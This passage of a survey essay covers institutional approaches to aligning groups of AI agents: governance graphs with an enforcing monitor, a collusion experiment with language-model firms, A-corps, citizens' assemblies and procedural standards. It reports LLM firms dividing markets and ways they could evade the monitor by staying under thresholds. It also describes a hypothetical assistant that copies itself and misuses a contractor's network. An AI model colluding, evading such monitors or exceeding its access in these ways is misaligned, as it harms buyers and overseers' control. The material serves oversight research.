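| Monitoring and oversight | Catch what the rules miss | Trained human overseers; staged attacks; a watch for clusters of agents whose joint abilities suddenly grow |
| Regulation | Let outside authorities hold someone to account | Legal liability; compulsory insurance; limits on how much computing power one group can gather |

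Several layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each layer independently missed one harmful act in ten, all four would miss only one in ten thousand, but if they all missed the same acts, together they would still miss one in ten. Tomašev and colleagues state this condition, but it may be hard to meet when agents and their AI monitors are copies of the same model. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came mostly from copies of one model.

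The second layer still requires each agent to be aligned, so here institutions supplement the alignment of members and don't replace it.

### How a governance graph works

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, rely much less on the members. They assume that agents may have any goals, including deceptive ones, and try to make good conduct pay anyway. Their main tool is a governance graph, a map of the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In one version an agent can be Active, Warned, Fined or Suspended. The graph works as follows:

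1. Designers publish a manifest, a machine-readable document that lists the states, the permitted moves, the evidence that triggers each move and the penalties.
2. A monitoring program called the Oracle compares the agents' recorded actions and messages with the manifest, and opens a case if it finds evidence of a violation.
3. A second program, the Controller, checks that the manifest permits the proposed move and carries it out.
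4. The agent's new state changes what it earns or what it may do. A fined agent loses money, and a suspended one loses some or all of its powers.
5. Good conduct, or sometimes just the passage of time, returns the agent to the Active state. A fined agent can also earn credits that reduce its penalty.
6. A permanent log records every step, so that people can check it later.

A function δ takes an agent's current state and an observed signal and gives its next state, so the same conduct can have different consequences depending on the agent's record. For example, δ(Active, signs of collusion) = Warned, but δ(Warned, signs of collusion) = Fined.

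The manifest uses a grammar that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom developed for human institutions. A full rule states whom it covers, whether they must, may or must not do something, what the act is, when the rule applies, and what happens if someone breaks it. Without a stated consequence, it is only a norm. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training and prompts give agents norms, which the agents may override under pressure, whereas a governance graph adds consequences for breaking them.

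If an action is worth *u* to an agent and brings a sanction *S*, the agent's payoff is *u* − *S*. When *S* is greater than the most any agent could gain by departing from the desired conduct, no agent benefits from departing alone. This proof does not cover collusion, in which agents depart together. To deter collusion, the sanction has to exceed what each agent gains when all of them cheat.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that graphs make large groups easier to check. Testing every pair in a group of 100 agents takes 4,950 tests, and the number grows with the square of the group's size. With a graph, people would need to verify it only once and then track one state per agent. This seems too optimistic, because verifying the graph includes checking that the penalties exceed the gains from misconduct, and those gains depend on who is in the group. For example, a fine may be more than two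 agents could steal together but less than each agent's share of what fifty could steal.

### An experiment on collusion

In a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a governance graph on simulated firms run by language models. They used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms each made two goods over many rounds. Lin and colleagues (2024) had found that language models in such a market tend to divide it between them, even when they can't talk to each other.

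The figures from that earlier experiment show why. Suppose each firm can make one good for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the costs reversed for its rival, and each good's price starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for every unit produced. If each firm maximizes its profit given the other's output, both goods sell for about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper good and acts as a monopolist, the price is $70 and each earns $1,800. Buyers pay more per unit and get 60 units of each good instead of 73.

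Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, the firms simply tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion, but there were no consequences for breaking the ban. In the third, the firms operated under a governance graph and received a notice every round about their standing and how to improve it. Fines took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm could produce nothing for several rounds.

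Each arrangement had 90 runs, in which GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against either a copy of the same model or one of the others. A score from 0 to 4 measured collusion by how far one firm dominated each good and how far each firm specialised, compared with competitive play.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
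| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The written ban had mixed effects. With two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

These results are good evidence that enforced rules can change how such models behave, but weaker evidence about the alternatives. The ban was a passage in a prompt, so its failure doesn't show that training a model against collusion would fail. The graph combined fines with reminders and advice, and the main comparison doesn't separate their effects.

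The graph seems to have worked partly by punishing firms until they changed their behaviour. The Controller took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a penalty deters collusion only if its probability times its cost is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the example above, dividing the market gains each firm about $356 a round. A fine of 35 per cent of its $1,800 profit is $630, which deters a calculating firm only if its chance of being fined each round is at least 56 per cent.

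A more serious problem is that the Oracle looked for much the same things the collusion score measured. Both firms could keep making both goods in the competitive proportions but cut output until the price reached $70. Each would then earn about $1,582 a round, more than under competition, and buyers would pay the full monopoly price. The run would still score 0, because neither firm would dominate or specialise more than under competition. The Oracle also looked for sudden moves in the same direction, but the firms could avoid these by cutting output gradually. Lower profits don't show that buyers were better off either, because the fines also reduced profits.

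### Testing a model together with its rules

GPT-5 Mini's results also support testing models inside the institutions where they will work. Against a copy of itself, it scored 2.93 with no rules, 3.60 with a written ban and 2.07 with the graph, so a single score can't describe how much it colludes. Shen and colleagues' experiments similarly suggest that members' conduct alone is not enough to judge an organisation.

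Because a governance graph is separate from the agents, researchers can run the same agents under different manifests, or different agents under the same one. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recommend searching for loopholes, such as misconduct that stays just below a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues want testers to attack whole collectives as well as single agents, and to recertify agents after fixing a weakness. A successful test would then apply only to the combination of models and rules tested, so anyone who changed either would need to test again.

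### Alignment as the cost of misconduct

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies a similar idea inside a single AI system. Property rights can make theft a worse option than trade without making people less greedy. Chai wants to design the system so that good conduct is likewise the best strategy for each of its parts.

The proposed system has five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing resources. If the system made up an answer to satisfy a user with little computation, the knowledge module would detect a conflict with its stored facts, and the modules that produced the answer would get fewer resources in later rounds. Over time, answering honestly should take fewer resources than making up answers. People would still choose the modules, set how strongly each restrains the others, and watch for warning signs, such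 as the rules module losing nearly all its resources.

Chai reports no experiment, and the example shows how easily such a system can penalize the wrong thing. Modules lose resources when their answers conflict with stored facts, so if a stored fact is false, a true answer will be penalized too. Chai also warns that every module might settle on bland answers that lose few resources and provoke no conflict. Nothing would then push the modules to change, even though the system would be of little use.

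### Normative institutions

Sanctions only help if people agree on what deserves them. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute builds on a theory by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast about how groups reach that agreement. In their theory, a group has a stable order when its members reliably punish the same conduct, even when it didn't harm them personally. The punishment may be as mild as criticism or a refusal to do business. To coordinate, members need a "classification institution" that tells them which conduct is wrong. This may be just group discussion in a small band, or courts and legislatures in a modern state.

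Imagine an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A local official asks it to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The retailer's instructions mention only price, quality and reliability, and no list could cover every such case. The agent needs a way to find out what its community would think of the decision.

The essay proposes Model Specification Institutions to provide this. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards for agents and judge example cases. Agents could submit new cases while working and get an answer from a human jury or a program that predicts what a jury would decide. AI developers would not choose the members. A retailers' association might set up one to stop its members' agents from giving in to political pressure.

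Unlike a governance graph, this approach does not rely on sanctions alone. The essay distinguishes normative competence, the ability to predict and avoid punishment, from normative compliance, following the community's judgments even when nobody would notice a violation. An agent with only normative competence could look for violations that are hard to detect.

The proposal would also have agents help punish others, for example by refusing to deal with a company that ignores court orders. This could make mistakes more damaging. Human buyers hear about an accusation at different times and judge it differently, but if thousands of purchasing agents consulted the same service, one wrong answer could shut a supplier out of a market within hours.

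### One legal identity for many agents

A sanction also has to reach the right target. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an AI assistant improve a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because some of these agents have been using a defence contractor's network. Several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the network.

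The law needs to connect the act to a person, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. It also needs to find the set of agents whose shared goals led to the act, which they call thick identity. In their analogy, Anna gets the blame for whatever her identical twin, Betty, does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty.

One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own but AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its managing agent would have a secret digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as buying things for up to $100. The law would treat anything an agent did with these credentials as the A-corp's act, even if the agent had exceeded its authority.

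This deals with the problem of deciding where a group agent begins and ends, because people set the boundary before anything goes wrong. Arbel and colleagues also predict that A-corps will develop coherent goals, because managing agents would have a strong reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. This prediction is less certain, since ordinary companies face similar pressure and many survive for decades with departments that work against each other.

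The threat of losing money also does little to deter an A-corp with few assets. One with $1,000 can lose only that amount, even if it causes $50,000 of damage. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability but would consider changing the rule if it proved too lenient. Under limited liability, owners normally lose only what they invested, although courts can sometimes make them pay more.

### What each proposal would align

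The proposals have different bearers and standards, and some of them align a collective only indirectly.

| Proposal | Bearer | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based institutions | A court, agency or network as its roles organise it | What the roles require, and public values such as due process |
| Four layers of defence | A market or network of agents | The safety limits that its operators and regulators set |
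| Governance graph | The agents' joint conduct under the graph | The result its designers want, such as competition |
| Costs inside a system | One AI system made of modules | The values that its designers turn into costs |
| Normative institutions | Each agent's conduct in its community | The community's current judgments about what is acceptable |
| A-corp | The A-corp as a single legal entity | The law |

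A governance graph could make a market more competitive even if every firm cared only about profit. So even if only a reflective agent can be aligned, that is no reason to think the graph would fail.

### A governance graph for the lending division

If the bank applied a governance graph to each member of the invented lending division, no one would get a warning, because every clerk and AI agent follows instructions. The Oracle would have to monitor the division as a whole.

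The board's policy suggests comparing approval rates for newcomers and others among applicants who would have repaid. But the bank can't see whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see whether they repay, or use a rougher measure, such as how many files with foreign records are still undecided at the ten-day limit.

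The bank would also need to decide who bears the consequences. Fining the clerks would achieve nothing, since they chose neither the limit nor the number of staff. Taking away the managers' bonuses makes more sense because the managers control both. Instead of penalizing anyone, it might be better for the division to keep unfinished files open, rather than closing them as refusals, whenever too many run out of time. This would help newcomers whatever the managers' motives.

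The managers might still satisfy the rule in bad ways. They could close the gap by cutting approvals for applicants with local records from 80 to 55 per cent, which would help no newcomer, or by approving newcomers without checking whether they can repay. The graph would therefore have to cover sound lending and speed as well as equal treatment. If a cyberattack shut the credit registry for a month, somebody would need the power to suspend the graph, or managers would lose their bonuses for delays they couldn't prevent.

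The other proposals would help with different parts of the problem. An A-corp running the division's AI agents would give a refused applicant one entity to sue, but it would not reveal that newcomers as a group were doing worse. A normative institution could tell the agents that closing a newcomer's unfinished file is unfair, if someone had already noticed the pattern. Following Chai's approach, the bank could charge the managers' budget for every good borrower the division loses, but it would again have to estimate who would have repaid.

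### Following the rules to a bad end

The same mechanisms can enforce bad rules. If a manifest required firms to keep to a production quota instead of choosing their output independently, its warnings and fines would help maintain a cartel. Chai accepts that designing an institution does not settle which values it should serve. That is a good reason not to treat enforcement as a source of values, but good standards also need to be enforced.

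Agents can also obey a good rule's wording while defeating its purpose, as the two firms would if they gradually cut output together. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they want to keep the triggers secret and change them over time. Pierucci and colleagues want everything in a public manifest, so that agents can predict the consequences of their actions and auditors can check the rules.

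Tax authorities combine the two approaches by publishing the rules and penalties but not which returns they will audit. A governance graph could do the same, which would make it harder for agents to time their misconduct between checks. Keeping the checks unpredictable would not help if the published rule measured the wrong thing. For example, a rule about market shares would not catch firms that raise prices without changing their shares.

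### Who aligns the rule-makers

Pierucci and colleagues concede that a governance graph moves the alignment problem from designing agents to designing institutions. This can still be worthwhile, because people can read and argue about one manifest much more easily than they can inspect the goals of hundreds of models.

Rule-makers have interests of their own. Chai gives the example of a legislator who writes tax loopholes for constituents, and concludes that an institution cannot be better than its designers. That conclusion is too strong, because even greedy people can adopt a fair rule, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose a slice, especially before they know who will cut. Designers are less trustworthy when they already know whom a rule will benefit, as a bank's managers usually do.

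Those who enforce the rules can go wrong too. Tomašev and colleagues warn that enforcement needs some central infrastructure, which powerful people or a patchwork AGI could take over, disable or use as a weapon. Evans and colleagues propose that separate AI systems audit one another. This avoids an endless chain of auditors, but it works only while the auditors have different interests and weaknesses.

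The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that rules and sanctions have a deeper limit, because even a powerful state depends on police officers, judges and officials who are willing to carry out its rules. Threats of punishment can persuade some of them, but others must then be willing to carry out the threats. Automated enforcement doesn't remove this dependence, because someone still controls the machines. An institution can rely less on each member's values, but some of its people or agents have to care about the standard when enforcing it requires sacrifice. How others can choose, challenge and remove these members is a question of legitimacy.

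### The institution as tool and bearer

One might also object that an institution cannot be both the tool that produces alignment and the thing whose alignment people judge. If a governance graph keeps the lending division aligned, it seems to be a tool like a staff handbook, which people don't judge as aligned or misaligned. If the graph is part of the division, the division seems to be aligning itself.

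But one part of a system can regulate the whole. A thermostat, for example, controls the heating system it belongs to. People can check whether the system, thermostat included, keeps the room at 20 degrees and, if it doesn't, whether the thermostat is at fault. Likewise, the board can judge the lending division together with its governance graph, and then ask whether the graph helped.

The objection is much stronger when the institution's rules are also the standard for judging its alignment. If being aligned just means complying with the manifest, then relaxing the manifest would make a market better aligned. The collusion experiment comes close to this problem because the Oracle and the collusion score rely on similar measures. The prices buyers pay would be a more independent test. The lending division can be judged against the board's policy, which is separate from the graph. A year without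 warnings would show that the division had stayed within the graph's thresholds, but the bank would still have to find out how many of the newcomers the division refused would have repaid.

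## Procedural alignment through how decisions are made, contested and reversed

A governance graph can enforce an unfair rule as easily as a fair one, so the newcomers in the lending example also need a way to challenge the people who write the rules. Procedural alignment judges a collective mainly by how it makes decisions, how people can contest them and whether it can reverse them, rather than by its values or results. An auditor can check a bank's records, hearings and appeals without deciding whether the bank has a point of view.

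### Rawls and two claims about process

The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971):

- Perfect: people know what a fair result would be and have a procedure that is sure to produce it. Letting one person cut a cake and the other choose is an example, if equal slices are fair.
- Imperfect: people know what a fair result would be but have no sure way to produce it. A trial should convict only the guilty, but even a well-run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person.
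- Pure: nothing makes a result fair except the procedure, which people must actually carry out. If gamblers freely make a series of fair bets, whatever division of the money they end up with is fair.

Procedural alignment can mean that a good process tends to produce good results, as a trial tends to produce correct verdicts. It can also mean that the process is itself the standard, so a collective that follows it is aligned whatever it decides.

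In the lending division, the board's policy requires equal treatment for applicants who are equally likely to repay. No hearing or appeal could make approval rates of 80 and 55 per cent for such applicants meet that requirement, so here a good process can only help as a trial does, by making the right answer more likely to be found. But the policy also calls for quick answers, and it doesn't specify how many extra days of waiting one more sound loan is worth, so perhaps the only right answer to that question is whatever a fair process would produce.

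Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, make a similar distinction between reasons for letting the people an AI system affects decide how it should behave, some of which are about results. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority vote among three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and among 101 about 98 per cent. But if each voter's chance is 40 per cent, a majority vote among 101 is right only about 2 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes that voters' judgements are independent, which they are not if everyone trusts the same misleading report. Finally, it assumes that there is a right answer, which is more plausible for "will this applicant repay?" than for "how long should applicants wait?"

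Other reasons are about coercion. Because people disagree deeply about values, nobody can justify an AI system's rules just by showing that they are correct. Defenders of democratic methods hope that giving everyone a say will justify them. Steingrüber and Baum think an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces its users only if those users can't easily buy meat some other way.

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) considers groups of agents that repeatedly choose between options with uncertain rewards. It argues that measures of fair outcomes impose values from outside, and proposes judging the process instead, by asking whose preferences shaped each decision. But a designer who requires equal influence also imposes a value.

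### Five tests for the lending division

Process is a useful standard only if people can check it. The table applies five tests to the lending division, supposing that refused applicants can appeal to a senior clerk who checks only whether staff followed the rules.

| Criterion | What an auditor would ask | Lending division |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable decisions | Can an outsider find out who or what decided, on what evidence and under which rule? | Partly. Each file shows that its time ran out, but nobody records why newcomers' files wait longer |
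| Revocable authority | Can someone overrule or remove the people who set the rules? | Yes. The board can overrule the managers, though it doesn't know that it needs to |
| A hearing for those affected | Can applicants put their case, including when managers set the rules? | No |
| Correction of errors | When a rule causes the error, does the rule change? | No. A successful appeal changes one decision |
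| A real chance to leave | Can applicants go elsewhere at little cost? | Only if other banks would judge them differently |

Traceability requires a record of what people and AI agents did, since their own accounts may be wrong. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) compared the procedures AI systems were told to follow with logs of their actions. Compliance was 97 per cent for audit instructions, 4 per cent for privacy instructions and zero for file instructions. The paper argues that training on people's ratings can't fix this if the raters don't see what the system did. So if the lending division's first AI agent reports that it asked a foreign bank for an applicant's records, an auditor should look for the request itself.

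A hearing about a single case may come too late to change a deadline that managers have already set. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes between the legitimacy of the outcome, the procedure and the wider structure, which includes who sets a system's objectives. Its hypothetical example is hiring software that recommends equal proportions of applicants from each group. The outcome looks fair, but applicants can't correct mistakes, and disabled people had no part in developing the software.

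People may also need to challenge the categories that a system uses. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) includes this in what it calls procedural standing, the capacity of affected people to influence, contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about a system. If the bank counts a file as complete only when all the records are local, a newcomer needs a way to challenge that definition. An appeal that only checks whether the clerk applied it correctly won't help.

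How much protection people need inside an institution depends partly on whether they can leave it. *An Organizational Coase Theorem* describes a trade-off in which constitutional constraints matter more as leaving becomes harder. A bank with many competitors may therefore need fewer safeguards than a tax office, which nobody can leave. But if every bank in town uses the same AI agent to estimate the risk of default, an applicant refused by one will probably be refused by the others. For this reason, Steingrüber and Baum recommend keeping several differently aligned AI systems available.

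The division does badly on these tests. To make them a well-defined target, the bank would have to set the pass marks in advance. For example, it might require a recorded reason for every refusal and a review of any rule that causes more than five successful appeals in a year.

### Where the Axionic sceptic agrees

These criteria resemble the conditions the Axionic essays set out for a coalition to remain an agent. *Sequence 12* lists four: members share context, they can take authority back, they can trace decisions, and they can leave without bringing down the whole system. *Agency Under Authority* (2026), a summary of another essay in the project, calls for clear limits on what an authority may decide, visible constraints, and ways to leave.

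Someone who accepts the Axionic argument would therefore give the bank much the same advice as someone who favours procedural alignment, but they would describe a failure differently. If the division kept no records and nobody could overrule its managers, the proceduralist would call it misaligned, while the Axionic sceptic would say only that it was not an agent. The sceptic has still given an auditor a standard that the division can meet or fail, but would not call meeting it alignment.

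They disagree more about size. *Sequence 12* holds that the four conditions are hard to maintain as a group grows. This is plausible for shared context, since the employees of a large bank can't all know one another's work. But traceability can survive in much larger groups, as air accident investigations show, and so can revocable authority, since the voters of a large country can dismiss its government.

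The conditions in *Sequence 12* also protect the coalition's members more than the people it affects. A lending team of six friends could share context, trace every decision, replace their leader and leave whenever they liked, and still turn newcomers away. The team would fail the proceduralist's requirement that those affected get a hearing.

### Deliberative technology

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want to steer governments, companies and AI systems according to the will of the people they affect. Following Hobbes, they define a person's will as the preferences that remain after deliberation and lead to voluntary action, so mindlessly swiping through a social network reveals nothing about it. They record a group's will in a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each statement about a possible future. Each entry shows how closely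 the statement matches that person's will.

An "alignment system" finds out what people want, identifies the available actions, predicts their effects, assesses how well those effects fit what people want, and carries out the best action. Formally, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σ<sub>τ</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*x*<sub>*i*,τ</sub> | *x*, *a*) φ(*x*<sub>*i*,τ</sub>, *w*).

Here *P* is the probability that taking action *a* in the present state *x* leads to state *x*<sub>*i*</sub> at a later time τ, and φ measures how well that state fits the people's will, *w*. The formula adds this up over all possible states and future times. Real institutions can only approximate each part.

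Konya and colleagues leave open how to combine many people's wills into one decision. Suppose 90 applicants mildly favour the ten-day limit and score it 0.1, while ten newcomers strongly oppose it and score it −1. A majority vote would keep the limit, but a rule based on the average score, −0.01, would narrowly reject it. As with the theorem on combining judgements, recording people's views more accurately won't settle which rule to use.

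Some deliberative tools are designed to find agreement between opposing camps. On Polis, people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software sorts voters into two groups with similar opinions and multiplies each statement's support in one group by its support in the other. A statement supported by 95 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other scores 0.285, while one supported by 60 per cent of each scores 0.36. If the groups are equally large, the first statement has more supporters overall, but the second is a better basis for compromise.

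In 2015 Taiwan's government used Polis to decide how to regulate Uber. Participants began in two opposed camps but eventually found several points of agreement. Audrey Tang, who led the process and later became digital minister, took these points into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and new regulations followed. By 2023 more than 200,000 people had taken part in similar consultations on dozens of issues.

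In Libya, the United Nations used another tool, Remesh, to consult people on both sides of the civil war. Military leaders agreed to a ceasefire a week after the first public dialogue. The timing is weak evidence that the dialogue helped, because the leaders were already negotiating.

Ireland's example is more informative. From November 2016 to April 2017, an assembly of 100 people, selected to be representative of the population, spent five weekends considering the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion. Sixty-four per cent of its members supported allowing abortion without restrictions up to 12 weeks. Parliament had to respond to the assembly but could have rejected its advice. It called a referendum instead, and in May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional restrictions. The similar figures suggest that the assembly gave a good indication of what an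 informed public would want, though campaigners also used its report to persuade voters.

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, which uses language models to draft statements that people with different views can support, and to revise them after participants criticize them. According to *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues distinguished in 2025 between processes that give advice and processes with binding results. In Ireland, for example, the assembly gave advice and the referendum was binding.

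The technology can't give people influence that those in charge refuse to share. Konya and colleagues expect opposition from people who would lose power, and suggest that reformers may have to "hijack" an institution's existing decision process. In their ideal system, which they imagine in a new colony on Mars, citizens make most important decisions directly. An executive handles emergencies, and the citizens' body can dismiss the executive's members.

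### Alignment as continuing governance

The deliberative approach focuses on finding out what people want. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that alignment can fail in two other ways even when people have agreed on what they want. LaCroix starts with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party acts on another's behalf but may not do what the other wants. For AI systems, misalignment can come from the objective the system pursues, from what its principals can't see, or from conflicts between principals.

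The official aim of predictive policing is to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which partly measure where police have been. More patrols in a neighbourhood lead to more arrests there, which lead the software to recommend more patrols. The residents have the least access to the system and the least power to correct it.

Different institutions can work on each source of misalignment. Regulators and liability law can change the objectives, audits and incident reports can provide information, and public consultation can change whose interests count. Fixing one problem may worsen another; for example, including more groups makes it harder to write one clear objective. LaCroix therefore thinks people can never finish aligning a complex system, and should keep asking whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it.

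LaCroix writes about artificial agents with human principals, but the underlying theory came from human organisations, so it applies well to the lending division. The ten-day limit is a poor proxy for good service. The bank can't see which refused applicants would have repaid. Applicants want loans, while depositors want the bank to be careful with their money.

Continuing governance can still have a well-defined target at any given time, even though the standard keeps changing. Laws change too, and courts can still judge an act by the law in force at the time. The bank could likewise judge this year's lending by this year's policy while it considers a new one.

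LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure misalignment with a complex objective, because a reliable measure would already give us a better objective. This is too strong. The bank could approve a random sample of the applications it would otherwise refuse and learn that the deadline is a bad proxy, even if the results came too late to guide each day's decisions.

Like the Axionic essays, LaCroix expects alignment to become harder with scale, but for different reasons. General-purpose systems work in more settings and affect people with more varied values. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is easier to align because its task is narrow. On this account, the difficulty grows gradually, so the question of alignment remains meaningful at any size.

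### When a fair process reaches a terrible decision

The most obvious objection to judging alignment by process is that majorities can fairly vote for terrible things. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, notes that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. If the bank gave every applicant a vote on the ten-day limit, the newcomers could speak and vote but still lose, leaving their approval rate at 55 per cent.

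One reply is that a good process can correct its mistakes. Ireland's history supports this reply, since 66.4 per cent of voters chose in 2018 to repeal a constitutional amendment that 66.9 per cent had approved in 1983. But unless the right answer changed in between, one of the two votes was wrong, and a later reversal can't undo everything that happened in the meantime. For example, a newcomer who couldn't buy a house last year may find that someone else now lives in it.

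People can also limit what a process may decide, as constitutions do when they protect basic rights from ordinary majorities. *Position* argues for a minimum standard of this kind for AI systems, under which no law could make it acceptable for them to state falsehoods. Such limits answer the objection, but accepting them means giving up the claim that process is the only standard. It is more modest and more plausible to claim that a fair process can settle the choices those protections leave open.

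LaCroix also objects to the idea that a fair process is enough for alignment. Iason Gabriel, in a talk that the University of Oxford advertised, argued that AI systems should follow principles produced by fair processes, because their makers need to justify them to the people they affect. LaCroix replies that agreement on a process mainly reduces conflict between principals. The newcomers and the bank could agree on a fair policy, and the managers could still turn it into a bad deadline without anyone noticing.

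### Choosing the process

Any decision process includes values. Equal votes, for example, are based on the view that everyone should count equally. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, because a process must itself be justified before it can justify its results. Some people might reasonably reject equal votes on the ten-day limit, since a newcomer with a family to house has more to lose than someone borrowing for a holiday.

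A proceduralist can reply that people who disagree about results often agree about how to settle their disagreement, and that the process can include a way to change its own rules. A procedural standard still depends on starting values, as does every other standard. The board, for instance, had to decide that equal treatment mattered before it could write its policy.

Steingrüber and Baum also warn that a process relying only on what everyone accepts may produce principles too weak to guide anything. All the applicants might agree that the bank should be fair but disagree about whether foreign records deserve extra time. Someone would then have to add the details and could impose their own values. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining experts with public participation. In the lending case, statisticians could estimate how many newcomers a longer deadline would help, and applicants could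 help decide whether the extra wait was worth it.

### Consultation without influence

An institution can also hold a hearing and ignore it. Suppose the bank invites newcomers to a meeting, thanks them for their views and keeps the limit, as its managers had already decided to do. The bank might still pass a careless test of whether it held a hearing.

The bank could have listened sincerely to the newcomers and still refused them, so their loss doesn't prove that it ignored them. A better test is whether anything they could have said would have changed the result. Auditors can look for evidence by checking whether the managers considered other options, answered the newcomers' main arguments in writing and had ever changed a rule after a similar meeting. An independent panel with the power to suspend the limit would protect the newcomers more, because their influence would no longer depend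 on the managers' goodwill.

Whether a decision is advisory or binding is an imperfect guide to how much influence people have. The Irish assembly could only advise, yet it led to a change in the constitution. A binding vote can give people little influence if someone else chooses the question and the options.

### Full-stack alignment

The strongest alternative to a purely procedural standard is that institutions should serve what people value, which a fair vote may fail to reveal. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to align AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time (*Full-Stack Alignment*, 2025). Like Korinek and Balwit, they think fitting an AI system to its operator's goals isn't enough.

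One view is that values often become distorted as they pass through institutions. Someone joins a social network hoping for meaningful connection. The company measures this as daily use, advertisers see it as a chance to show ads, and investors see it as quarterly revenue. Each might respond efficiently to its own measure while the user becomes lonelier. Consulting people more won't fix this if the questions cover only these measures.

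Edelman and colleagues reject two common ways of representing values. A list of preferences can record that someone put work before family, but not whether ambition or social pressure made them do it. A written principle such as "be helpful" is too vague. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, the principle doesn't settle whether giving them would help. Written principles can also fill up with political slogans that hide what people care about.

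They propose "thick models of value", which represent values along with the reasons for them and how they relate to one another. Such a model would exclude things like addictions and passing fads without dictating which values people should have. It could require that a value be part of living well rather than only a means to something else, or that a new value correct a mistake in an old one.

One existing method is the moral graph, developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. They asked people how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant to find out what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Someone who began by quoting the Bible might, after reflection, want the girl to be able to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one value to another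 in that situation would become wiser. The graph combines these judgements to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value had not won.

This approach gives grounds for criticising a fair vote, which pure proceduralism does not. If applicants voted for fast decisions because they had learned from the bank's advertising to equate speed with good service, a thick model might show that most of them cared more about an accurate judgement of whether they could afford the loan. Edelman and colleagues also suggest intermediaries that would bargain for large groups of customers and pay companies according to how much they improved customers' lives. Such an intermediary might pay the bank more for loans that helped newcomers settle, and nothing for a quick refusal.

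Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, and measuring how much a loan improves someone's life would be hard. *Agency Under Authority* suggests a deeper objection, that an authority becomes illegitimate when it claims to optimise outcomes *for* people instead of preserving their ability to choose. An institution could dismiss an inconvenient vote by claiming to know what the voters really value.

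Preventing this requires procedures for choosing whom to interview, which questions to ask and when a change of values counts as an improvement, and for letting other people challenge those choices. A plan by the Full Stack Alignment Task Force, a group of researchers and policymakers, calls for basic research, then agreement among experts, then wide adoption. A proceduralist would want the public involved before the experts agree. Much of the support for the moral graph also comes from participants' belief that the process was fair. If the lending division used a moral graph to rewrite its policy, newcomers would still need a way to object that the interviewers had misunderstood them.
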